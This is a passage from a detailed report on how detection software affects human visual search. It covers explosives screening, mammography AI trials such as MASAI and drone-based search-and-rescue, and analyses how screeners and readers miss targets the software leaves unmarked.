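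Screeners' ratings of how much they trusted the software were not significantly related to how often they acted on a frame or cleared an image without one. A supervisor who wants to know whether screeners rely too much on software would learn more by testing them with bombs that the software has not framed.

About two thirds of the bombs that screeners missed had a red frame around them, whether devices were in trays or in bags. With devices in trays, screeners missed 42% of the 12 framed bombs, or about five, and between two and three of the four unframed bombs. With devices in bags, they missed between six and seven framed bombs and about three unframed ones.

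### Wrong frames and missed knives

The 2025 experiment tested whether explosives-detection software can make screeners overlook other weapons. Huegli and colleagues analysed the answers of 99 professional screeners, who each judged 534 images of bags. Of the images, 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. Simulated software framed 48 of the bombs and put 32 frames on harmless objects.

The three groups of screeners differed only in where those 32 false frames appeared. For one group, they were all on bags with no forbidden item. For another, they were all miscues, on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image. The remaining group had 16 of each. Screeners had to click on the item they had found, so, unlike in many of the mammography studies, a lucky answer prompted by a frame could not count as a hit.

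Both groups that saw miscues found about 8 percentage points fewer knives than the group that saw none. The group that saw both kinds of false frame also found significantly fewer guns, but the group that saw only miscues did not. Guns are larger than knives and vary less in shape, so a screener may notice one even when a frame draws her attention elsewhere.

The result is unusually informative about attention because the software was not meant to find knives. It may be sensible for a mammogram reader to give some weight to the absence of a mark, but a frame that wrongly marks a harmless object as an explosive is no evidence that the bag contains no knife. The researchers had told the screeners that a false frame might appear in a bag with a gun or knife elsewhere, so sensible reliance on the software can't explain why they missed more knives.

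Huegli and colleagues suggest that the frame may make screeners stop searching, as people sometimes do after finding one target. But response times did not differ significantly between the groups. The screeners may have spent their time checking the framed object instead of searching the rest of the bag. Eye tracking could distinguish these explanations, but the experiment did not use it.

The loss of 8 points may understate the effect of a single miscue, because it is an average over all 32 knives. Only 16 of them were in bags with a false frame in the group that saw only miscues, and only eight in the mixed group. If the whole loss came from those knives, a miscue lowered the chance of finding a knife by about 16 points in the first group and 32 points in the second.

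The mixed group might have suffered more from each miscue because its screeners had less reason to keep looking after a false frame. In the group that saw only miscues, a frame on a harmless object always meant that the bag held a gun or a knife, so screeners could learn to keep looking. In the mixed group, half the false frames were on bags with nothing to find, which made a false frame a much weaker clue, and it would be weaker still at an airport.

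Miscues should also be less common at an airport than in the experiment. If software puts false frames on 7% of bags, roughly 7% of the bags with knives will have a false frame. Even if detection fell by 32 percentage points on those bags, screeners would miss only about another 2% of all knives. With false frames on 20% of bags, they would miss about another 6%. These estimates assume that false frames are no more likely on bags with knives than on other bags, and that the effect is the same when knives are rarer.

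All three groups used software, so the experiment compared the effect of miscues with that of other false alarms, but not with unaided search. In the 2022 experiment, however, explosives software without miscues made no difference to the detection of knives, so an unaided group would probably have performed like the group with no miscues.

Screeners found most of the bombs that the software missed. The three groups found 90–93% of all bombs, although the software framed only 75%. Even if screeners found every framed bomb, they must have found at least 60–72% of the unframed ones. The table compares this with the earlier experiments.

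| Experiment | Where the bombs were | Bombs the software framed | Unframed bombs that screeners found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, described by CASRA | In bags, complete bombs only | 21% | At least 73% |
| 2025, Huegli and colleagues | In bags | 75% | At least 60–72% |
| 2022, Huegli and colleagues | Inside devices in trays | 75% | 40% |
| 2022, Huegli and colleagues | Inside devices in bags | 75% | 18% |

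The software framed the same share of bombs in the last three rows, so its hit rate can't explain why the results differ so much. Most likely, they differ because a device hides the parts that screeners have learned to recognise. Bombs were also more common in the 2025 experiment, at 12% of images instead of 4%, which should have made screeners more willing to report one. A high miss rate for unframed targets may therefore be due more to the targets than to the software.

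### Sending every framed bag to a hand search

The 2022 and 2025 papers both recommend sending every framed bag straight to a second search, the alternative described earlier. Airports can enforce this automatically or instruct screeners to do it.

This would solve the problem of ignored frames. If the second search found every bomb in the framed bags, *h* in the earlier formula would be 100%. Based on the 2022 results, overall detection would then rise from 54% to 85% for devices in trays and from 39% to 80% for devices in bags.

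But every bomb still missed would be in an unframed bag, where the screener's own search is the only protection. She might search these bags more carefully if she no longer had to judge the frames, or she might come to rely on the software to find bombs. Neither experiment tested this. An airport could open some unframed bags at random, but opening 5% of them would find only about 5% of the bombs they contain.

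The rule also does not fully protect against missed knives. Opening a framed bag may reveal a knife, but a test for traces of explosive will not. The screener therefore has to examine the whole image even when she knows the bag will get a second search.

The number of false alarms limits how many airports can follow the recommendation. CASRA cites simulations in which a checkpoint could give 5% of bags a second search without extra staff, and considers 20% impractical. Newer scanners use computed tomography, which builds a three-dimensional image from many X-rays. In 2021 airports and manufacturers expected these machines to bring false alarms below 5%, which would make the recommendation practical and give screeners less reason to ignore frames.

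However, better detection software could make the remaining explosives harder for people to find. Suppose one bag in 100 contains a simulated explosive. If the software framed 75% of explosives and 9% of other bags, about one unframed bag in 360 would contain an explosive. If it framed 90% and 5%, the figure would be about one in 940. The screener would have fewer explosives to find unaided, but they would be rarer among the unframed bags, and people tend to miss rare targets.

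Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, went a step further and tested flagged-only review, in which the software hid the bags it judged safe. Eighteen students searched simulated subway baggage, six at each level of software accuracy (70%, 80% and 90%). They worked with simple "danger" or "safe" messages and with messages that showed how confident the software was.

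Students whose software was right 70% of the time were reluctant to let it hide bags, and some felt they had to check every bag it classified as safe. When the software was right 90% of the time, students gave hiding bags the highest trust ratings of the three arrangements, though with six students per group most of the differences were not significant. At 90%, the software still hid three of every 30 forbidden items.

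When these students could see every bag and received simple messages, they did about 11% better than the software alone, measured by the gap between the signal detection curves. When the messages gave confidence levels, the students did worse than the software. In the experiments with coloured dots, by contrast, graded marks helped. Zhou did not count the forbidden items that students found in bags labelled safe, so the experiment can't show how many of the software's misses they would have caught if it had not hidden those bags.

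## Results from breast screening programmes

In the experiments with mammograms, researchers chose the cases, and no patient depended on the answers. Screening programmes avoid both problems, but when a reader misses a cancer, nobody finds out until the woman develops symptoms or a later mammogram shows it. Programme studies also tend to report totals, which show whether screening with software finds more cancers but not how well readers detected the cancers that the software left unmarked.

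### Older CAD in American clinics

American clinics adopted CAD quickly after the FDA approved it for mammography in 1998. In 2007 Fenton and colleagues published a comparison of screening at 43 facilities, seven of which used CAD. According to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy*, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% with CAD, biopsies rose by 19.7%, and the cancer detection rate did not change. The drop in specificity means that clinics recalled about 128 of every 1,000 healthy women instead of 98.

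According to the US National Cancer Institute, Fenton and colleagues estimated that for each additional woman whose cancer CAD helped find, clinics falsely recalled 156 women and did unnecessary biopsies on 14. The estimate presumably relies on a small rise in detection that the study could not distinguish from no change. A second study by Fenton in 2011 again found more recalls and no clear gain in detection.

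The types of cancer detected may have changed even though the total did not. Lång and colleagues note that in Fenton's data, detection of in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms, with no matching rise in invasive cancers. The rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), but in situ cancers typically appear as calcifications, so one would expect a rise like this if the marks mainly helped with calcifications.

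Fenton's results show the harm from false marks more clearly than any harm from absent marks. A 2015 study by Constance Lehman and colleagues bears more directly on absent marks. It covered about 500,000 American screening mammograms read with CAD and 130,000 read without it. The ASCO Post reports that the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both ways had lower sensitivity with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97).

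An odds ratio compares the odds of finding a cancer, not the percentages found. If these radiologists found 90% of cancers without CAD, their odds of finding one were nine to one. An odds ratio of 0.53 would reduce those odds to about 4.8 to one, which means finding 83% of cancers. The confidence interval for that percentage runs from 72% to just under 90%, so the true loss could be anywhere from negligible to severe.

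Comparing each radiologist's readings with and without CAD rules out the explanation that weaker radiologists used CAD. The result is also consistent with reliance on CAD, because radiologists who trusted the software to find cancers would miss more of those it left unmarked. But this was not a randomised trial, and the radiologists read different women's mammograms with and without CAD, so the cancers in the CAD group may have been harder to see. A radiologist's skill or working conditions may also have changed between the two sets of readings.

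The odds ratio also combines marked and unmarked cancers, so it cannot distinguish between two possible causes of the loss. If radiologists were relying on CAD, most of the loss should be among cancers it had not marked. If they had grown so tired of false marks that they dismissed correct ones too, much of the loss should be among marked cancers.

### One reader with CAD against two readers

In much of Europe, two people read each mammogram, so the practical question there was whether CAD could replace one of them. The CADET II trial tested this on film mammograms from 31,057 women at three English centres. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* reports that, of every 30 women, one had her mammogram read only by two readers, one only by a single reader with CAD, and 28 both ways. This allowed the two methods to be compared on the same mammograms for about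 29,000 women.

*Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?* reports that a single reader with CAD detected 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women and two readers detected 7.06, a difference of about one cancer in 29,000 women. The single reader recalled 3.9% of women and the pair recalled 3.4%, so the single reader with CAD would recall roughly 145 more women in every 29,000.

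CADET II shows that CAD could improve detection about as much as a second reader. It doesn't show how many cancers a single reader would have found without CAD, because the trial didn't include that comparison. A meta-analysis cited by Lång and colleagues found that double reading detects 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. If that held in CADET II, a single reader without CAD would have found about 6.6 per 1,000, and CAD would have added about 0.4. That gain could be the net result of a slightly larger benefit on marked cancers and a loss on unmarked ones.

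A second reader searches the whole film and can find a cancer that CAD software would have left unmarked. When CAD replaces the second reader, only the remaining reader can catch the cancers that the software misses, so any tendency to treat unmarked areas as clear matters more.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on current AI comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and only those scoring 10 went to two radiologists. The software also marked roughly the top 1% as extra high risk, and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false. Sixteen radiologists took part, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's mammograms to read.

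*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the women after at least two years of follow-up. The case counts for interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
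|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI makes readers worse overall.

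Radiologists recalled only 39% of the women whose mammograms the software rated as extra high risk, despite the instruction to recall them. In the trial's first 40,000 AI-supported screenings, 136 of the 189 women recalled from this group had cancer.

Lång and colleagues concluded from those early results that access to the AI's scores and marks did not seem to cause harmful automation bias, because the false-positive rate had not risen. But the false-positive rate is evidence only about errors of commission, in which readers follow a wrong alarm. Readers who rely too much on low scores will clear more women, which should reduce false positives but increase the number of missed cancers.

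### What interval cancers count

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. In MASAI, sensitivity is the number of cancers detected at screening divided by the total number of screen-detected and interval cancers. For the AI group, this is 338 out of 420.

Interval cancers are the best available measure of what readers missed because counting them doesn't require anyone to look at the mammogram again. Ordinary screening has no other way to promptly count the cancers that every reader overlooked. Interval cancers also matter to patients because they tend to be more aggressive than the cancers that screening detects.

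The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but chance could easily explain the difference, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers aimed to show that AI-supported screening would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and the trial did show this.

Many interval cancers grew after the screening or were present but invisible on the mammogram. UCLA Health's *AI could help improve early detection of interval breast cancers* describes a classification that separates these from reading errors and from faint signs that a reader might or might not have been expected to act on. Lång and colleagues cite reviews in which about 20–30% of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the earlier mammogram. At that rate, about 16 to 25 of the 82 interval cancers in the AI group would have been clear oversights, so even a large proportional rise in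 such oversights would barely change the total.

If a reader overlooks a slow-growing cancer, it may cause no symptoms before the next screening, in which case it never counts as an interval cancer. Randomisation should have given the two MASAI groups similar numbers of cancers, but after follow-up doctors had found 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Some of the 65 extra cancers may be due to chance, and some may be cancers that would never have caused harm. The rest probably have counterparts in the control group that nobody has found yet. The next round of screening should show how many there are.

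### Who read the low-risk mammograms

A radiologist looked at every mammogram in MASAI, including those the software scored as low risk. A single radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 7, and saw the score but no marks. The trial therefore tested a form of marked-image review with fewer second readers, not flagged-only review.

Lång and colleagues break down the cancers that radiologists found in the first 40,000 AI-supported screenings, which gives some idea of what reviewing only the flagged images would miss.

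| AI score | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | About 210 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | About 14 |

If nobody had read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 7, the programme would have saved about two thirds of its remaining readings and lost at most six of 244 cancers. With 238 cancers, it would still have been ahead of the control group, which had 203. (It might not have lost all six, because Swedish screening also recalls some women who report symptoms such as a lump.)

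But the six are only the cancers that radiologists found while knowing that the software had given a low score, and readers without that information might have found more. Hernström and colleagues say that they wanted the score to introduce a "beneficial bias", making radiologists less inclined to recall women with low scores and more inclined to recall those with high ones. This builds the sensible use of a missing alarm, described earlier, into the procedure, but it also lowers the chance of finding a cancer with a low score.

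### Which cancers the software misses

In a study of 1,097 breast cancers, AI missed 14%. The effect of those misses depends partly on whether readers would have found the same cancers without AI. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* provides evidence on this because the researchers applied AI to mammograms that radiologists had already read without it. Its sample contained 949 cancers found at screening and 305 interval cancers.

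| AI score | Found at screening | Interval cancers | Share found at screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 26 | 109 | 19% |
| 8–9 | 43 | 74 | 37% |
| 10 | 880 | 122 | 88% |

Without seeing the software's output, radiologists had found 19% of the cancers it scored low and 88% of those it gave the top score. Some of the low-scoring interval cancers had probably not yet appeared at screening, so neither radiologists nor software could have found them.

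The table also suggests that radiologists and software tend to find the same cancers. This limits how many more cancers a programme would miss by leaving low-scoring mammograms unread, since radiologists would miss most of the cancers in them anyway. It also limits how much the software's marks can help radiologists. At the same specificity as the first reader, the software alone had almost the same sensitivity, 68.3% compared with 68.6%.

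Updating the software does not necessarily help it detect interval cancers. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45%. The update mostly helped with cancers that radiologists were already finding, so a developer who reports only those cancers would overstate the update's value to radiologists.

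AI can still point to some cancers that people overlook. At UCLA, the software used in MASAI gave a score of 8 or higher to 76% of the mammograms that radiologists had read as normal before an interval cancer appeared. But about 23% of all the women in the first MASAI analysis also had scores that high, and a high score for the whole mammogram doesn't mean the software marked the cancer.

Invasive lobular cancers, which can be subtle on a mammogram, may deserve closer attention in MASAI. Radiologists found 31 of them in the AI group and 40 in the control group, although they found more cancers of the most common invasive type in the AI group (204, compared with 155 in the control group). A Spanish study that Hernström and colleagues cite also found relatively fewer lobular cancers with AI.

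One would expect this pattern if the software tends to give lobular cancers low scores and readers trust those scores. But a difference of nine cancers could also be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues mention a retrospective study that does not support the idea that lobular cancers get low scores. Even if the loss is real, it may have come from having one reader instead of two.

### How a programme can gain while readers miss more unmarked cancers

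The MASAI figures show how well a gain on marked targets could hide a loss on unmarked ones, as the earlier formula for joint sensitivity allows. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers' sensitivity on cancers the AI missed fell from 71% to 39%. If the low scores in MASAI reduced detection as sharply, radiologists who had not seen the scores would have found about 11 cancers among the 30,464 low-risk women instead of six. The AI group's total would then have been 249 cancers instead of 244, against 203 in the control group, so the loss would not have been noticeable from the totals.

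The number of interval cancers would not show it either, because a difference of five could easily be due to chance, and some of the five cancers might not appear within two years.

To look for such a loss, researchers need to know which cancers in the control group the software would have missed. They did not run the AI on the control group's mammograms during the trial, but they can do so afterwards. Lång says her team is doing this to compare radiologists' performance at low and high scores (Allegretto, *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*). The team is also reviewing the interval cancers to find out which were visible on the earlier mammograms.

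This comparison will be hard to interpret for low scores, where the control group had two readers and the AI group had one. If the AI group found fewer of these cancers, the lack of a second reader could be the reason. There will also be very few cancers to compare. At the rate in the first analysis, radiologists in the full trial would have found about eight cancers among the AI group's low-risk women, so only a very large drop in detection would be clear.

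Mammograms with a score of 10 allow a fairer test, because two radiologists read them in both groups. Some of these will have marks only in the wrong places. If the researchers record where each cancer was, they can check whether the AI group found fewer of the cancers on these wrongly marked mammograms than the control group did. The AI group's readers also saw the high score, which should have made them search harder, so if they still found fewer, that would be strong evidence that misplaced marks do harm.

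Even then, the results would describe 16 mostly experienced radiologists at one centre using one system. The radiologists may also have changed how they used it. The advantage in detection rose from 20% in the first analysis to 29% in the full trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that growing trust in the AI may be one reason. That trust could also make readers less careful with low scores, and Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could increase over time.

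### Keeping the software's opinion from the first readers

A programme can avoid some of this influence by having people decide before they see the software's results. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes how the British GEMINI study did this. Two people read each mammogram, with a third to settle disagreements, and none of them could see the AI's results. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI had flagged her mammogram for recall, two or three senior readers looked again with the suspicious areas marked.

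A reader who never sees the AI's marks can't be reassured by a missing one. She might still search less carefully if she knows that the AI will check her work, as the students in the safety-net experiment did. But in this arrangement the AI can only add recalls, so a missing mark can't overturn a decision to recall someone.

The arrangement saves no reading time, and it may reduce the benefit. Hernström and colleagues compare MASAI's 29% gain in detection with gains of only 4–5% in two other studies of AI, from Sweden and Hungary. In one of them, radiologists saw the AI's information only at a meeting to discuss difficult cases. The timing might explain the difference, but the studies also used different software.

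### Programmes that leave some mammograms unread

The Spanish trial led by Elías-Cabot directly tested flagged-only review against ordinary double reading of the same mammograms. It used the same software version as MASAI.

According to AuntMinnie, the AI strategy reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. Detection improved with ordinary digital mammograms but stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image of the breast.

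The rise in detection amounts to a net gain of about 31 cancers among 31,301 women. The AI strategy missed every cancer that ordinary readers found in the discarded mammograms, but it found more than enough additional cancers in the mammograms that radiologists still read to make up for them. If the roughly 20,000 discarded mammograms held detectable cancers at the rate in MASAI, about one in 5,000, they would have contained about four. The true number could be higher, because two radiologists who don't know that a mammogram has a low score may find more cancers than one radiologist who does.

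A programme that adopted the strategy permanently would no longer have the parallel double reading to reveal these cancers. If a software update or a new X-ray machine made the software discard more cancers, the first sign might be a rise in interval cancers a year or two later. Having people read a random sample of the discarded mammograms would be quicker, but at one detectable cancer per 5,000 discarded mammograms, a sample of 10,000 would be expected to contain only two.

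## Studies and field reports from aerial searches

There is little direct evidence from aerial searches. Some experiments have tested whether pointing out one target in a landscape makes people overlook another, but they used simulated military scenes, not drone photographs. Reports from real searches describe people found with the help of software, but seldom say whether anyone was visible in the images the software didn't flag.

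### Military targets in simulated terrain

In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) tested a simulated helmet display that marked only some targets. Sixteen people, half of them from the military, looked for tanks, soldiers and land mines in images of hilly terrain on three walls of a room. The display marked every tank, half the mines and none of the soldiers. It marked a target with an arrow that pointed towards it and turned into a sighting symbol when the target came into view.

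One trial in ten also contained a nuclear device, which the display never marked. Participants knew that reporting it took priority over everything else, and it contrasted more strongly with the background than the other targets did. It was always within 15 degrees (about one and a half fists held at arm's length) of a tank or a soldier. They found 72% of the devices near an unmarked soldier, but 53% of those near a marked tank.

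Participants missed more devices near the tanks even though the arrow had led them to the right part of the terrain. In a real search, a missing person might be far from any mark, so following the marks wouldn't bring the searcher any closer.

But the rules of the experiment probably made the loss larger. Participants could report only one target per trial, and the scene went dark after they did. The arrow led them to the tank quickly, which left them less time to notice the device. A rescuer can keep looking at a photograph after checking a mark. If participants could have done the same, they might have found some of the devices they missed.

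The 72% isn't an unaided baseline either, because all participants used the display throughout. When no arrow appeared, they knew the scene still contained a target, so they had good reason to search all of it. A rescuer looking at an unmarked drone photograph can't assume that anyone is in it, because most photographs show nobody.

The marks in the previous experiment were always correct. *Display signaling in augmented reality* (Yeh and Wickens, 2001) compared fully reliable marks with marks that were 75% reliable. Sixteen military personnel piloted an unmanned aircraft and searched the terrain for camouflaged targets. Marks again helped them find the targets they expected and drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were smaller when the marks were less reliable. *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000) reports the same pattern,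 but probably from some of the same data, so it may not be independent confirmation.

If people react the same way to marks on drone photographs, searchers who have learned that the marks are often wrong will pay more attention to the rest of the image but get less help from the correct marks. Rescue software can produce many more false marks than the less reliable display did, so its marks may draw less attention away from unmarked people. But Yeh and Wickens found that more realistic images made people depend more on reliable marks, and a real photograph is more realistic than any of their scenes.

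More recent experiments showed weaker signs of harm. Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, asked people to search for a routine target, which was sometimes marked, and a rarer, more important target that was never marked. They searched on a wide desktop display, through an augmented-reality headset and in a moving virtual scene. Marks made the search more efficient in all three experiments, and people tended to follow them even when the marks were wrong. But people showed only a trend towards missing the unmarked priority target.

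Marks may also hide targets by covering them. In *Visual Search in Augmented Reality*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) attribute the loss in the earlier military experiments partly to clutter, because symbols drawn over the scene made small unmarked targets harder to detect. Someone reviewing drone photographs could solve that problem by briefly switching the boxes off, but this would help less if the boxes had already drawn her attention elsewhere.

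In one experiment, 24 people looked for objects around a room. An arrow in a headset cut the average search time from 10.2 seconds to 4.9 and the error rate from 19% to 7%. The arrow was always right and there was only one target, so the experiment shows how useful a mark can be but did not test whether wrong marks mislead people or whether a mark makes them miss other targets.

### Unusual colours in aerial video

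*Color anomaly detection and suggestion for wilderness search and rescue* (Morse, Thornton and Goodrich, 2012) describes software that helps searchers look for a missing person and their belongings in aerial images. It builds a model of the natural colours in a scene and picks out pixels that don't fit, such as those of a blue jacket on a brown hillside.

Thornton (2010), in *Unusual-Object Detection in Color Video for Wilderness Search and Rescue*, tested software that marks unusual objects in video. In a simulated search, participants were better at finding relevant objects when the video was marked, and how often they reported something irrelevant did not change significantly.

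This task is much closer to a rescue than the military experiments were, and the result is encouraging. But the gain is for all objects combined, and people could still have missed more of the objects that the software left unmarked than they would have without it.

The choice of software also affects what goes unmarked. Software that detects odd colours may mark a dropped rucksack but not a person in a brown coat, while software that detects human shapes may do the opposite. *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR* (Manzini and Murphy, 2023) reports that the photographs researchers use to develop person detectors often leave out rucksacks and clothing, or include them as examples of things to ignore. A rescuer who checks only what such software marks could therefore miss a clue that would have led to the person.

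### How teams review drone photographs

Most drone searches have relied on people looking at a screen. *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (Murphy and Manzini, 2023) cites a count by the drone manufacturer DJI of 1,002 people saved in 600 incidents. Murphy and Manzini knew of only three real searches in which a team had used computer vision, and it found the missing person in only one of them.

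This account of how search teams work is based on more than two dozen incidents. A drone crew may first fly along roads, streams and open fields while the pilot watches the video. If that fails, the drone searches a whole area systematically, flying back and forth with its camera pointing straight down, and returns with between 1,000 and 50,000 images. Trained team members then examine the images one by one, a task called squinting, usually on a large monitor at the search base.

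At 30 seconds per image, one person would need over eight hours to review 1,000 images and more than 400 hours to review 50,000. Murphy and Manzini warn that squinters may already be tired from the search and tend not to examine the whole image. So a search without software can easily miss people too.

DroneXL's *LOC8 Plus Skydio Run Coconino's AI Search Engine* describes a search in which people reviewed 1,500 drone images and missed the victim, who appeared in several of them behind evergreen brush. That miss led to the development of Loc8, a program that several rescue teams now use.

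The Loc8 software flags an image if it contains even a single pixel of a colour the user has chosen. In Moose Lake, Minnesota, in 2024, a team looking for an older man with dementia used it to search for the red of his clothes. Within 90 minutes, it had flagged a group of red pixels that turned out to be him.

The sheriff's office in Coconino County, Arizona, which handles 140 to 150 search-and-rescue missions a year, also uses Loc8. In May 2026 Deputy Paul Clifton, who runs its drone programme, said that software might cut the number of photographs to review "from a thousand down to twenty". He said human eyes tire after ten minutes of this work. With 20 photographs instead of 1,000, reviewers could spend 50 times as long on each one in the same total time.

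But being careful won't help them find a person who is in one of the other 980 photographs. If the family misremembers the colour of a jacket, or the missing man has taken it off, the software may flag none of the photographs that show him. Mud could have the same effect, and Manzini and Murphy note that missing people are often covered in it when rescuers find them.

DroneXL describes the pilot and the search coordinator reviewing the short list but does not mention a later check of the remaining photographs. Some teams may still check them, since a team that finds nothing in the short list has a reason to go back to the rest, especially if it has no better place to search.

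Other programs direct people to a selection of images. SAR Technology's *Searchlight Image Locator* uses colour filters to display likely targets and hide most of the images that show only terrain. It has separate filters for forest, grassland, semi-arid land, alpine terrain, ocean and thermal images, and users can make their own.

SARUAV, a Polish program that detects human shapes, shows its results as yellow pins on a map. A list beside the map gives the places and the names of the photographs, and an analyst checks each suggestion in a panel below the list. Niedzielski, Jurecka and colleagues report in *First Successful Rescue of a Lost Person Using the Human Detection System* that the checking usually takes from a few minutes to a dozen minutes.

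The panel is centred on the object the software detected. This makes checking fast, but an analyst may not see the rest of the photograph unless she opens it. If the software marks a tree stump and misses a person 30 metres away, she could reject the stump and never see the person, even though both are in the flagged photograph.

A team can use any of these programs to decide which photographs to review first or which to review at all. Either way, the team starts with the photographs on the program's short list, but in the first case it then goes on to review the rest.

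### The search for Patricia Wu-Murad

Patricia Wu-Murad, aged 60, disappeared on 10 April 2023 while hiking a mountain trail in southern Nara, Japan. The police ended their search after three days. Her family then hired private ground and drone teams, who collected 128 photographs and 243 videos. They searched the imagery with Loc8 software and by eye but found no sign of her. On 3 May, the family asked for help from the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue, where Murphy and Manzini worked.

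Manzini and Murphy took two frames per second from the videos, which gave them 18,759 images including the photographs. They considered this too many to inspect by hand, so they ran two kinds of software and looked at the images it selected. One was a person detector, which they ran after hasty training and again after more training. The other flagged unusual colours. The table compares the results with Deputy Clifton's estimate.

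| Search and method | Images | Selected for human review | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconino County, Clifton's estimate | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Wu-Murad, person detector after more training | 18,759 | 1,377 | 7% |
| Wu-Murad, person detector after hasty training | 18,759 | 1,522 | 8% |
| Wu-Murad, unusual colours | 18,759 | 5,234 | 28% |

The reviewers passed four images from the person detector to the search teams and none from the colour software. The three selections included at most 8,133 different images, so at least 10,626, or 57% of the total, got no human review at this stage. The private teams may have looked at some of these earlier, so this can't be treated as a review of flagged images only.

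After more training, the person detector had found 84–91% of the people in a standard set of test photographs, depending on the scoring rules. In the Wu-Murad images, however, it often mistook rocks, bushes and branches for people, and it routinely failed to detect members of the search team. These people were visible, and neither thick undergrowth nor a wrong description of a jacket explains the misses.

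Manzini and Murphy don't report how many searchers the software missed, so there is no miss rate to compare with the test result. Because they reviewed only some of the images by hand, they would have been more likely to notice a missed searcher in an image that the software had selected for another reason than in one that neither program had selected.

The software version used first, to get results to the search teams quickly, found only 54–61% of the people in the test photographs. This rate was not measured until the search was over. During a search, a team may therefore have to decide whether to look at the unflagged images without knowing how often its software misses people.

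The results of the test and the real search probably differ because people in the standard photographs are easier to see. They often wear clean, bright clothes and stand in the open or on a trail, and some are holding the controller of the drone that is photographing them. Missing people tend to seek shelter and go downhill, and injured ones may be lying in odd positions. A detector trained on easy examples will probably miss the kinds of people that human reviewers also find hard to see. If so, a second look at the unflagged images would find some of them, but fewer than one might hope.

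The colour software could miss people for a different reason. It found unusual pixels in almost every image, so Manzini and Murphy added rules to make the selection manageable. They discarded groups of fewer than 209 unusual pixels, and images with more than four groups. A patch of 14 by 14 pixels, which has 196, would be too small. In the photographs used to develop the person detector, a person typically occupied a box of about 64 by 64 pixels, so someone mostly hidden by leaves could easily fall below the limit. The four-group limit could also exclude an image that showed a person and several brightly coloured rocks.

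The selection was still large enough to cause the usual problems of searching for rare targets. If Wu-Murad appeared in just one of the 5,234 images, a reviewer would have had to recognise her among thousands of harmless patches of colour, and could have missed her even though the image was flagged.

Wu-Murad was still missing when Manzini and Murphy wrote about the search, and they could not tell whether the software had missed her in the images or the drones had never photographed her. They think the drones probably covered only a small part of the area, much of which was steep and thickly forested.

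### A rescue in Poland

Murphy and Manzini knew of only one success, a search near the village of Cergowa in south-eastern Poland in June 2021. A 65-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease left his house the day after a stroke and didn't return. Rescuers flew four drone flights and processed 782 photographs with SARUAV. The software detected him in a set of 121 photographs from one flight. Processing that set and checking the software's suggestions took less than six minutes. Rescuers reached him alive after he had been outdoors for more than 24 hours.

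A quick check of the software's suggestions was a sensible place to start, because the man was sick and looking through empty photographs would delay his rescue. Murphy and Manzini point out that he was in the open and in a normal posture, which made him much easier to detect than someone lying under trees.

Niedzielski and colleagues, several of whom worked for the company that makes SARUAV, also tested the software on ten flights over a total of 70 people, and it detected 67. With a sample of this size, the true detection rate for similar people and places could be from about 88% to 99%. The flights over forest took place when the trees had no leaves, so the rate could be lower in summer.

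A person counted as detected if the software found them in at least one photograph. This is reasonable, because one correct suggestion is enough for a rescue. The maker recommends overlaps of about 80% between successive photographs and 60–70% between neighbouring flight lines. On level ground, each spot would then appear in about 12 to 17 photographs, taken from slightly different positions.

The software can miss a person in most of the photographs and still find them in another. If it had an independent 30% chance of detecting someone in each of 12 photographs, it would miss them in all 12 only about 1% of the time. In practice, the chances are not independent, because the same branch or dull coat may cause a miss every time. The people who reviewed the 1,500 images in the search that inspired Loc8 also had several chances to see the victim and missed every one.

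When photographs overlap less, each spot appears in fewer of them, so there are fewer chances to detect a target. Murphy and Manzini suggest an overlap of 60%, which saves battery power and should still show each spot in at least two images. A miss rate for single photographs can therefore greatly overstate the chance of missing a target in one search and be roughly right for another.

### Why successes don't reveal the misses

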